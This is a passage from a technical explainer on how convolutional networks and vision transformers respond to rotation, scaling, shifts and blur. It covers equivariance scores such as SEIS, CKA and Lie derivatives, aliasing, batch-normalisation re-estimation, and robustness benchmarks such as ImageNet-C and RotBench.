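When the input picture is rotated by 90 degrees, a linear map applied to the first layer's activations recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. The first layer had therefore kept the information the classifier needed, but in an arrangement the later layers could not use. A linear map at the fifth layer recovers less, so some information has either been lost or taken a form that such a map cannot recover. Mirrored pictures need no map, and by the fifth layer almost every filter responds to them much as it does to the originals.

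In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, learned maps cut the error on shrunken pictures from 61% to between 45% and 50%, which suggests that a map works better than leaving the activations alone. Yet Lenc and Vedaldi say that a map is no better for either shrinking or mirroring.

The map's training objective also matters. From the third layer on, maps trained to reproduce the activations matched them more closely than maps trained for classification did, but gave more wrong answers. A small remaining difference can therefore greatly affect the readout. Sun reports a more extreme case with changes of hue, where a random map, fitted to no data, can score higher on a common geometric measure than a correctly fitted map while ruining the network's later computation.

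Quiroga and colleagues object that Lenc and Vedaldi's method covers only linear maps plus a constant, requires separate training, and gives results that are hard to interpret.

### SEIS, step by step

*SEIS* (Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores; Lin, Farrahi and Cai, February 2026) avoids training a map. It gives one score for whether spatial information survives a transformation and another for whether that information stays in place.

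Suppose a layer has 32 filters, each producing an 8 × 8 grid of activations, and a researcher passes 100 pictures and their transformed copies through the network. SEIS puts the originals' activations in a table with 64 rows, one per grid position, and 3,200 columns, one for each combination of filter and picture. It puts the copies' activations in a second table of the same form.

Many rows are nearly redundant, because neighbouring positions tend to have similar activations. SEIS uses singular value decomposition to combine the rows of each table into components, ordered by how much of the variance they explain. It keeps the leading components that together explain 99% of the variance. Without this step, the next calculation would be numerically unstable.

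That calculation is canonical correlation analysis, which finds agreement between two tables even if their rows do not match up. It takes a weighted sum of the rows in each table, giving two series of 3,200 numbers, and chooses the weights that make the two series correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. If a picture has moved one grid place to the right, the activations at a given position in the original reappear one place to the right in the copy, and the analysis can match the two without any information about the shift.

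Each pair i has a correlation ρᵢ between 0 and 1 and two lists of weights, wᵢ for the original and vᵢ for the copy. With r pairs, the scores are:

equivariance = (1/r) × Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) × Σ ρᵢ × |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, take a grid with two positions, left and right, and a transformation that mirrors the image. Suppose the left of the original matches the right of the copy with a correlation of 0.9, and the right of the original matches the left of the copy with a correlation of 0.7. The equivariance score is 0.8. The weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for one pair and the reverse for the other, so both cosines are 0, and so is the invariance score. If each side had instead matched the same side of the copy with these correlations, both scores would be 0.8. The invariance score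 cannot exceed the equivariance score.

To calibrate the scores, Lin and colleagues took activations from one convolutional layer for handwritten digits and transformed them directly, so they knew the correct result. They averaged 50 trials for each condition. Unchanged activations scored close to 1 on both measures, and a random baseline close to 0. When they shifted, rescaled or rotated the activations, or did all three, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance fell sharply.

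### How the scores change with depth and training

Lin and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared test pictures with copies rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and rescaled by up to 10%. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth. Invariance rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to about 0.34 in the deepest. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

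In another experiment, they compared networks trained with and without affine augmentation, which means adding rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the pictures to the training data. These are the scores for the deepest layer:

| Training | Equivariance | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| With augmentation | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The invariance of 0.28 without augmentation does not match the 0.34 from the depth experiment, although both describe the deepest layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from separate training runs or different random test transformations. The gap of 0.06 is almost half the apparent effect of augmentation on invariance, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

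Lin and colleagues conclude that augmentation strengthens both properties. The two scores are likely to rise together, because the formula for invariance includes the correlations that make up the equivariance score. If augmentation had raised all the correlations by the same proportion and left the formula's weights unchanged, invariance would have risen from 0.28 to about 0.28 × 0.62/0.45 = 0.39. Most of the rise to 0.41 may therefore reflect better-preserved information rather than less rearrangement of the activations.

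The training task also affects the scores. Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, so the network must keep track of position. At the layer between encoder and decoder, a network trained on both classification and segmentation scored higher on both measures than networks trained on either task alone. The network trained only on classification scored lowest. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its final step, which averages over all positions, so training does not penalise it for misplacing features.

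The decoder of a segmentation network turns the compressed representation back into a full-size map. In a simple convolutional decoder, equivariance fell from layer to layer. U-Net has direct connections from early encoder layers to late decoder layers. Its equivariance fell at first, then recovered as those connections brought back spatial detail.

Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and exchange information between them, behaved differently from convolutional networks. Mixers, which combine patches using simpler fully connected layers, fell in between. Lin and colleagues identify skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, and the way a network encodes each patch's position as important for preserving spatial structure.

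### Rearrangements that look like losses

SEIS's equivariance score can be low even when the network has kept the information. The method compares each filter's activations for the original with the same filter's activations for the copy, so it can track a signal that moves to another position but not one that moves to another filter. In the two-unit example, the quarter turn moves the signal from V to H, so comparing V with V finds no match.

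Schlesinger and colleagues used steerable networks to confirm this problem. In these networks, rotating the picture moves activations across positions and mixes them across filters in an exactly known way. The rotation loses no information, but SEIS scored the mixing across filters as if it did. The calibration tests could not reveal this weakness, because they moved activations only across positions.

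Schlesinger and colleagues instead use centered kernel alignment (CKA). It measures how similar the representations of each pair of pictures are, does the same for the transformed copies, and compares the two patterns of similarity. Swapping V and H in every representation leaves all the similarities unchanged, so CKA is 1, its maximum. They tested six kinds of task and found that training on rotated data raised the last layer's CKA in most cases, a change in the same direction as the SEIS result. Adding colour to grey pictures was an exception, possibly because that task depends more on texture than on position.

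CKA and linear maps can both miss preserved information when the rearrangement is nonlinear. Schlesinger and colleagues took the output of a filter that loses nothing under rotation and rewrote it as a set of weighted sums and squared weighted sums, a form they chose because real networks often contain squared quantities. Normalized mutual information remained at 1, so the information was intact. But the best linear map left an error of about 0.7, on a scale where a map fitted to shuffled pairs leaves about 1. CKA fell to 0.74, which was far above the 0.007 for the Sobel-X filter. When they randomly assigned each output a unique new value, CKA dropped to 0.04, even though no information was lost.

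Mutual information handles all these cases but is impractical for real layers. At full precision, the filter gave 45,707 different outputs for the 65,536 pictures, so even shuffled pairs appeared to share most of their information. For continuous activations, the exact calculation would require the network's response to every possible input. CKA also has the opposite weakness, since it barely changes when aliasing removes fine detail.

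### Information that does disappear

Some of the decline with depth comes from lost information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output. They trained a linear decoder on 40,000 small patches of each layer's input and tested it on 8,000 more. Their score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

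In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and ResNet18, scores for layers whose filters cover more than one position fell from close to 1.0 at the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. The score fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

How much a layer compresses its input predicted the score more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by dividing the number of components needed to describe 98% of the input's variance by the number of filters. Where this ratio was below 1, the layer had enough filters to represent nearly all of the variance, and the score was close to 1 at any depth.

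The scores are lower bounds on the information a layer keeps, because larger, nonlinear decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. The decoder also used the activations at only one position. Neighbouring positions receive parts of the same patch, so the whole layer may keep more. A classifier can lose details that do not help it choose a label, such as a dog's angle, without becoming less accurate.

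### Information that the readout does not use

A network can also keep information without using it. To find out what a representation contains, researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe does not show that the network relies on the property, because later layers may never access it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because the information may not be linearly decodable. A very flexible probe, however, may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation already makes easy to read.

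*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could tell if a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All the models recognised most upright photographs as upright, but none could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. GPT-5, for example, was right for 41% of photographs turned by 90 degrees and 59% of those turned by 270, while people were right for at least 97% of both. The study left open whether the image encoder failed to supply the angle or the language model failed to use it.

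Later probes suggest that the failure arises in the language model. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), linear probes used an encoder's features for a handwritten character and its rotated copy to choose among nine angles. They were right 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the encoder, against 11.1% for guessing. The probe for the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.3%, whereas the full model had recognised the rotation in only 9% of photographs turned by 270 degrees in Niu and colleagues' test. The tasks differ, since the probe also had the features of the upright character. But *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) also finds, with natural photographs, that this encoder preserves orientation.

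*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) compares linear probes with the model's own answers on the same examples. Probes at many layers of the image encoder predicted the angle more accurately than the model's answers did, most consistently for coarse angles. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because only they were trained for the task.

Vision-language models do not seem to lose visual information as it passes through the language model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues studied six visual tasks on which these models often do no better than chance. They probed the visual representations at every layer and got about the same accuracy as from the image encoder alone. Tuning the prompt improved the models' answers somewhat but did not bring them up to that accuracy.

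## What do rotation, scaling and blur do inside a network?

The operations inside the network determine whether a harmless change removes information or only rearranges it. Rotation and scaling move the parts of a picture, while blur removes fine detail without moving them. A sideways shift is the simplest movement, because every part moves the same distance, and it reveals a problem that also affects rotation and scaling.

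### Why a one-pixel shift can matter

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so when the dog moves one pixel to the right, each filter's activations should move one place to the right. If the layer computes an activation at every position, this holds exactly, except near the borders. But most networks repeatedly downsample their activations to save computation, often by keeping every second value in each direction. Suppose a row of activations is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 0, 0. After a shift of one place, the row is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the same rule gives 1, 1, 1.

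This effect is called aliasing. Any row of values is a sum of waves, and according to the sampling theorem, representing a wave reliably takes at least two samples per cycle. The alternating row completes a cycle every two pixels, so keeping every second value leaves one sample per cycle, and the wave looks like a constant.

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) compared, at each layer of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the representation of a shifted picture with the shifted representation of the original. The shifts were circular, so pixels that left one side re-entered on the other and the borders had no effect. The two representations matched exactly before the first downsampling step. After it, they matched exactly only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels. Each further downsampling step doubled that number, which reached 32, the full width of the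 picture, after the fifth step.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before downsampling, which removes the waves that the remaining samples cannot represent. Zhang applied this to max-pooling, a common downsampling operation that takes the largest value in each small group. Max-pooling is equivalent to computing the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result, so Zhang inserted a blur between the two steps. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a blur that weights each value and its two neighbours in the ratio 1:2:1 has this effect:

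| | Original row | Shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| With blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Both rows add up to 3 with blur, but to 2 and 4 with ordinary max-pooling. The sums matter because many networks average each filter's activations over all positions just before the readout.

With the longest of three blur filters, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. The three filters raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. Doubling the number of layers instead raised the rate of matching labels by only 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2.

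### Why blurring is not a complete remedy

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, argue that blurring before downsampling guarantees stability only in a linear network. Real networks also apply a nonlinearity to each activation separately, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In an example adapted from theirs, blurring and downsampling a single spike gives 0, 4, 4, 0, while doing the same after shifting the spike one place gives 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0.

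They tested six pre-trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In one test, they cropped a square from each picture and moved the crop by one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank each picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. One version of ResNet50 had a flip rate of 14% in the first test and 29% in the second, and the older VGG16 had 5% and 11%. With Zhang's blur, a one-pixel shift of a small picture on black still changed about 15% of answers.

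Removing downsampling altogether solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without downsampling on CIFAR-10, and it was exactly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling. However, such a network would require too much computation for large images.

Later designs keep the downsampling. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) made the output exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, without removing the aliasing. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) removed aliasing from the nonlinear layers as well as from downsampling.

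When a real camera turns slightly, new scenery enters at one edge, so the shift is not circular. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel picture. They used the network's representation to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the match. Even in the alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match for about 10% of pictures.

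### Rotation

A convolutional layer repeats its filters across positions but not across orientations. A simple filter that measures how quickly brightness changes from left to right responds most strongly to a vertical edge. When the edge turns by an angle θ, the response falls to cos θ times its original value. A ten-degree turn leaves 98% of it, a 45-degree turn 71% and a quarter turn nothing. Filters tuned to a narrower range of angles lose their response sooner. Another filter can respond to the turned edge only if training has produced one for that orientation, and later layers must then treat the two filters' activations alike.

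Rotation also moves most of the picture. Turning a photograph ten degrees about its centre moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels. Within any small area, the rotation is therefore roughly a shift plus a slight turn. Azulay and Weiss point out that aliasing matters for smooth transformations like this too, because each part of the object shifts by a different amount.

Rotating an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also affects the activations through interpolation and filled-in corners. Interpolation softens fine detail, since a point halfway between a black pixel and a white one becomes grey. After a ten-degree rotation, about 7% of a square frame lies outside the original picture and has to be filled in.

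A quarter turn of a square picture is a cleaner test of orientation because it requires no interpolation and leaves no empty corners. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) rotated photographs of 200 bird species this way and found that three convolutional networks changed their answers for 52% to 61% of them. One of the three, AlexNet, was also tested in a version trained on flowers, which changed only 18% of its answers. The researchers attribute the difference to flowers looking much the same at any angle. The study recorded only answers, so it doesn't show how far the activations moved.

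ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224-pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. It turns every patch into a vector using the same linear map and adds a code for the patch's position. A one-pixel sideways shift replaces one of the 16 columns in every patch. Only shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels move patches intact, and the patches then receive different position codes. Rotation changes both the contents of the patches and their arrangement. The linear map doesn't relate a patch to its rotated copy, so the network has to learn that relation from its training pictures.

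### Scaling

Filters and patches stay the same size in pixels when the objects in an image are scaled. Suppose the dog's fur forms stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, a frequency of 0.125 cycles per pixel. Halving the photograph's width and height doubles the frequency to 0.25, so a filter tuned to the original stripes responds weakly and one tuned to finer stripes responds more. Stripes that repeated every 3 pixels would have to repeat every 1.5, which is too fine for the pixels to represent, so the resizing software must either remove them or let them alias.

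Enlarging the photograph so that an ear grows from 30 to 60 pixels may mean that the ear no longer fits inside the area that a given unit covers. In ViT-B/16, an ear 32 pixels wide spans two patches if it lines up with the grid. At one and a half times the size it spans three, so the network has to recognise it from a different number of vectors.

A mismatch in size cannot explain the effect of very small changes. Azulay and Weiss also enlarged pictures on a black background by a single pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels. At about this size, moving or resizing a picture by one pixel changed around 30% of the more modern networks' answers. Aliasing is the more likely cause, because enlarging a picture by one pixel barely alters any frequency in it but moves different parts by different fractions of a pixel.

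For pictures about 220 pixels wide, close to the size two of the three networks expect, the share was only around 10%. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the photographs in ImageNet, which usually show the subject large and in the centre. Training on random crops teaches a network to tolerate shifts and changes of size, but mainly for pictures that resemble the training photographs. To test this, they took ordinary crops and measured how closely each resembled its ten nearest training pictures. The flip rate was near zero for the most typical crops and approached 30% for the least typical.

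### Assigning the error to layers

Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss errors that arise between pixels. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, therefore measured how a network responds to an extremely small transformation. Let f be a layer or a whole network, and let gₜ be a transformation by the amount t, such as a rotation by t degrees. They transform the input, apply f, undo the transformation on the output and compare the result with f(x). The Lie derivative is the rate at which the two diverge:

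Lf(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx) − f(x)] / t

The Lie derivative is zero if f is equivariant. A list of label probabilities has no position or angle, so a whole classifier's output has no transformation to undo, and the formula measures departures from invariance. Gruver and colleagues square the entries of the Lie derivative and average the squares over the outputs and then over pictures to get a single figure, the local equivariance error. For example, if a shift of 0.1 pixels lowers one of two probabilities by 0.01 and raises the other by 0.01, the entries are about −0.1 and 0.1 per pixel. Each square is about 0.01, so the error for that picture is about (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01.

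The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to divide the error among layers. If layer h feeds layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df × (Lh)(x)

The first term is the error that f introduces. The second is the error from h, multiplied by df, the rate at which f's output changes with its input. In a longer network, each layer's contribution is its own error, amplified or reduced by the layers after it. Suppose h has an error of 2, and f halves its input and adds an error of 1. Each layer then contributes 1, and the total is 2. If f's error were −1 instead, the contributions would cancel. Gruver and colleagues report only the size of each contribution, so the sizes can add up to more than the total error.

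In convolutional networks, much of the error for shifts came from downsampling and from pointwise nonlinearities, such as the ReLU, which act on each activation separately. Pointwise nonlinearities cause no error when the picture shifts by whole pixels, but they create higher frequencies. Squaring a wave of 0.3 cycles per pixel, for example, produces one of 0.6, which looks the same as 0.4 on a grid of pixels. When the picture shifts by a fraction of a pixel, this false wave moves by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction.

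Whole-pixel shifts of the picture become fractional shifts deeper in the network. After one downsampling step, a one-pixel shift of the picture is a shift of half a pixel on the coarser grid, and after five it is 1/32 of a pixel. This explains how Zhang could find perfect equivariance before the first downsampling step even though nonlinearities cause errors later.

In vision transformers, the largest share of the error came from cutting the picture into patches and converting them to vectors, which is equivalent to a convolution with heavy downsampling. The other nonlinear operations each contributed about equally to the rest. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which Gruver and colleagues take as evidence that aliasing is the main cause in all three cases. The measure covers only tiny movements. For a large rotation,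 the lack of filters for the new orientation may matter more than aliasing.

They also compared 410 pre-trained classifiers. More accurate networks tended to have a lower equivariance error for shifts, rotation and shearing (slanting the picture). At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly. A trained transformer can therefore be more equivariant than a convolutional network, although its design does less to ensure this. Larger models, more data and newer training methods reduced the error more than adding Zhang's blur to ResNet-50 did. Those changes also improve accuracy, so the correlation between accuracy and equivariance, like the one Petrini and colleagues found, need not be causal.

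Shifman and Weiss's results for two later networks fit this pattern. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and DINOv2, a vision transformer, had similar accuracy (83.5% and 84.1%). A random one-pixel shift changed which picture ranked as most similar to the original in 14% of cases for ConvNeXt-L and 15% for DINOv2. With the most damaging one-pixel shift, the figures were 34% and 38%. The test is strict, because two pictures of the same class may be almost equally similar to the original, and a tiny change can then reverse their order.

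Learned equivariance also weakens on unfamiliar images, much as Azulay and Weiss found for atypical crops. Gruver and colleagues measured higher equivariance error on new ImageNet images than on the training images, and higher error still on microscope and retinal images. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

### What blur removes

In Gaussian blur, the weights for averaging neighbouring pixels follow a bell curve with a width of σ pixels. The blur multiplies a wave of frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so fine detail fades much faster than coarse shapes:

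| Length of one cycle | Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Left after blur, σ = 1 | Left after blur, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |
| 10 pixels | 0.10 | 82% | 45% |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 29% | 0.7% |

Blurring the image with σ = 2 preserves the dog's outline but removes most of the texture of its fur. First-layer filters that detect fine texture then barely respond, while the responses of filters that detect broad patches of colour change little.

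Blur causes a further problem in the many convolutional networks that use batch normalisation. For each filter, this operation subtracts the mean activation and divides by the standard deviation. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards, it uses fixed values stored from the training set, which no longer match the activations when the pictures are blurred.

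Suppose a filter's activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp pictures, and blur lowers these to 4 and 1. If batch normalisation still uses the stored values from sharp pictures, the normalised activations have a mean of (4 − 10)/4 = −1.5 instead of 0, and a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1. A ReLU directly after this step outputs zero for almost every input. (This example leaves out batch normalisation's learned scale and offset.) Recalculating the stored values from blurred pictures returns the normalised activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

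### Re-estimating the stored values

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated the batch normalization means and variances from corrupted pictures, without using labels or changing the network's weights. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached 48.7% using only 32 pictures for each corruption and severity.

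The early layers seem to matter most. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Benz and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7% by re-estimating the values in only the first third of the network. Doing the same in only the last third raised it to just 74.5%.

The benefit depends on the type of blur. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, the average error on defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur fell from 64.9% to 55.7%, but the error on Gaussian blur fell only from 58.1% to 57.4%. When Benz and colleagues tested a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.6% for motion blur but stayed at about 83% for defocus blur.

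A ResNet-20 trained on defocused pictures reached 91.7% accuracy, so lost detail cannot fully explain the lack of improvement for defocus blur. Using the information that remained probably required different filters. Estimating from 32 pictures may also have hidden a small gain. The same procedure lowered accuracy on brightened pictures from 90.4% to 82.6%.

Re-estimation also requires pictures that share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities, re-estimation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

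Batch normalisation is not the underlying cause of the sensitivity. Schneider and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which calculates its values from each picture and stores none. Its error score was 72.4, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. With batch normalisation, the score was 76.7 using stored values and 62.2 using re-estimated ones. The researchers conclude that corruption also shifts the activations of networks without batch normalisation, where the shift is harder to correct.

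Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 have no stored normalisation statistics to re-estimate, because they use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance separately for each patch's vector. Blur still changes how they process a picture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how widely each patch in ViT-B/16 spreads its attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on other patches. The difference between sharp and blurred pictures changed sign between the early and later layers. The paper's interpretation of the sign is inconsistent, so it is unclear whether blur first narrows or widens attention.

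## Does a stable answer mean stable activations?

Rotation, scaling and blur all change a network's activations, but most robustness tests record only its answers. A stable answer does not guarantee stable activations, because the readout responds to only some changes in them.

### How tests score the answer

ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, is used to measure how often a network answers wrongly. For each kind of corruption, they add up the network's error rates at five levels of severity and divide by AlexNet's total, which adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7%.

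A low mCE may only mean that a network makes few errors on clean photographs, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compare how much corruption raises each network's error rate. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 40% to 80% and a newer network's from 20% to 64%. The newer network makes 64/80 = 80% as many errors in fog, but its error rate rises by 44 points, compared with AlexNet's 40, so its relative score is 44/40 = 110%. Many of the networks they tested beat AlexNet on mCE but did worse on the relative score.

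Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test set, ImageNet-P, is used to measure how often a network's answer changes, whether or not the answer is right. It consists of short sequences in which a photograph slides, turns or changes size slightly from one frame to the next. In the sequences where the size changed, ResNet-18 gave different answers to neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide this share by AlexNet's and call the result the "flip rate", but most later studies use that term for the share itself.

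The two test sets can rank networks differently. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 made its answers more accurate on corrupted photographs but less consistent between frames. Changed answers can also cancel out in the accuracy score. Wani and colleagues found that shifting the picture sideways made 694 of a vision-language model's right answers wrong and 618 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although about 6% of the answers changed.

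A stricter test looks for the worst case among natural changes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. They tried 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. These are the accuracies of their standard networks:

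| Pictures | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Losing the edges of the pictures does not explain the drop in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues placed the ImageNet pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%. The angles that caused errors were scattered, so a test that tries only a few can easily miss them. A network could be right at 10 and 20 degrees but wrong at 15. A search that followed the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, found fewer failures than ten random tries did.

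### Newer scores

*DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C scores (lower is better) for recent image encoders, each with a linear classifier trained on top. The encoder DINOv3 scored 19.6, its predecessor DINOv2 scored 24.1, and SigLIP 2, which was trained on captioned images, scored 30.0. If these are mean corruption errors on the AlexNet scale, all three are less than half of ResNet-50's 76.7. Accuracy on clean photographs cannot explain the differences, because SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate on those than DINOv3 (89.1% against 88.4%).

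Models may do well on ImageNet-C partly because they have seen similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web, and so in many recent models' training data. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small, unrelated pictures of matching colours. Across 58 models, accuracy on these distortions was much lower and varied more than on ImageNet-C. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

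More accurate models have not always been more consistent between frames. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports ImageNet-P scores for CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. The ResNet50 version had a mean flip rate of 113.7, which means its answers were less stable than those of AlexNet, whose rate is set at 100. A much larger version scored 76.8.

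Scores for vision-language models use other reference points. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) averages over 49 corruptions and divides by the errors of its own reference model, so Qwen3-VL-30B's score of 62.9% on one set of questions cannot be compared with a score relative to AlexNet.

For worst-case shifts, Shifman and Weiss developed a method that chooses which crop of the picture to pass to the network. With a shift of one pixel, it achieved a worst-case robustness of about 95% while keeping accuracy above 80%. The method works with existing networks and needs no further training, so it stabilises the answer without making the network itself less sensitive to shifts.

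### One movement, two readouts

In the earlier two-unit example, rotating a picture moved the representation from (3, 4) to (4, 3), a shift of 45% of the control distance. Whether the answer changes depends on the readout. Suppose one readout adds the two activations and answers "dog" if the sum is above 5. The sum is 7 before and after the rotation, so the answer stays the same. Another readout subtracts the second activation from the first and answers "dog" if the difference is positive and "wolf" if it is negative. The rotation changes the difference from −1 to +1, so the answer changes from "wolf" to "dog".

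| Readout weights | Score at (3, 4) | Score at (4, 3) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 7 | unchanged |
| (1, −1) | −1 | +1 | flips |

The same reasoning gives a general rule for linear readouts. Let the readout compute a score for each label by multiplying the representation h by that label's weights and adding a constant. Let w₁ be the weights of the chosen label and w₂ those of a rival, and let m be the gap between their scores. For the strongest rival, this gap is the margin. If the representation moves by d, the constants cancel and the gap becomes

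new gap = m + (w₁ − w₂) · d

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The rival overtakes the chosen label when the new gap is negative. Only the part of d that points along w₁ − w₂ matters, and the shortest movement that closes the gap has length

m / |w₁ − w₂|

For the subtracting readout, the chosen label is "wolf" and the gap, measured as the score's distance from zero, is 1. The weight vector has length 1.41, so the boundary between the two answers is 1/1.41 = 0.71 away. The rotation moves the representation 1.41 directly towards the boundary, twice the distance needed to reach it.

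Movement along the boundary doesn't change the answer, however large it is, but even a tiny movement across the boundary can. Under the adding readout, the representation could move from (3, 4) to (7, 0), a distance of 5.66 (179% of the control distance), and the sum would still be 7. But if that readout required a sum above 6.9 for "dog", lowering both activations by slightly more than 0.05 would flip the answer, a movement of only about 2% of the control distance.

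In a layer with many units, movements in most directions have little effect on any one gap. ResNet50's last representation has 2,048 activations, so a movement in a random direction typically changes the gap by about 1/√2,048, or 1/45, as much as a movement of the same length straight towards the boundary. This is only a rough guide, since a rotation doesn't move the representation in a random direction, but it suggests why an answer can stay the same after a movement many times longer than the shortest one that would change it.

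The margin can also shrink without the answer changing, as when the dog photograph's margin fell from 3.0 to 0.5. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 kinds of corruption. They found that a model can keep its answer while its probabilities for the options support that answer less. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. Recording the probabilities reveals changes that leave the answer the same, but still only those that pass through the existing readout.

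### What follows from stable features

Kvinge and colleagues split a network into f₁, which computes the representation, and f₂, which turns the representation into the output. They prove that if a transformation g leaves the representation unchanged, so that f₁(gx) = f₁(x), then the output is also unchanged, because f₂ receives the same representation. The reverse does not hold, since f₂ can give the same output for two different representations, as the adding readout does.

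A flipped answer means that the representation changed at every layer through which all the information passes, but an unchanged answer doesn't show whether it changed at those layers. Likewise, a network can still be invariant as a whole even if none of its individual layers is.

The guarantee requires exact invariance, which Kvinge and colleagues rarely found in trained networks. If the features are only nearly invariant, whether their remaining movement changes the answer depends on the margin, and later layers can amplify that movement before it reaches the readout.

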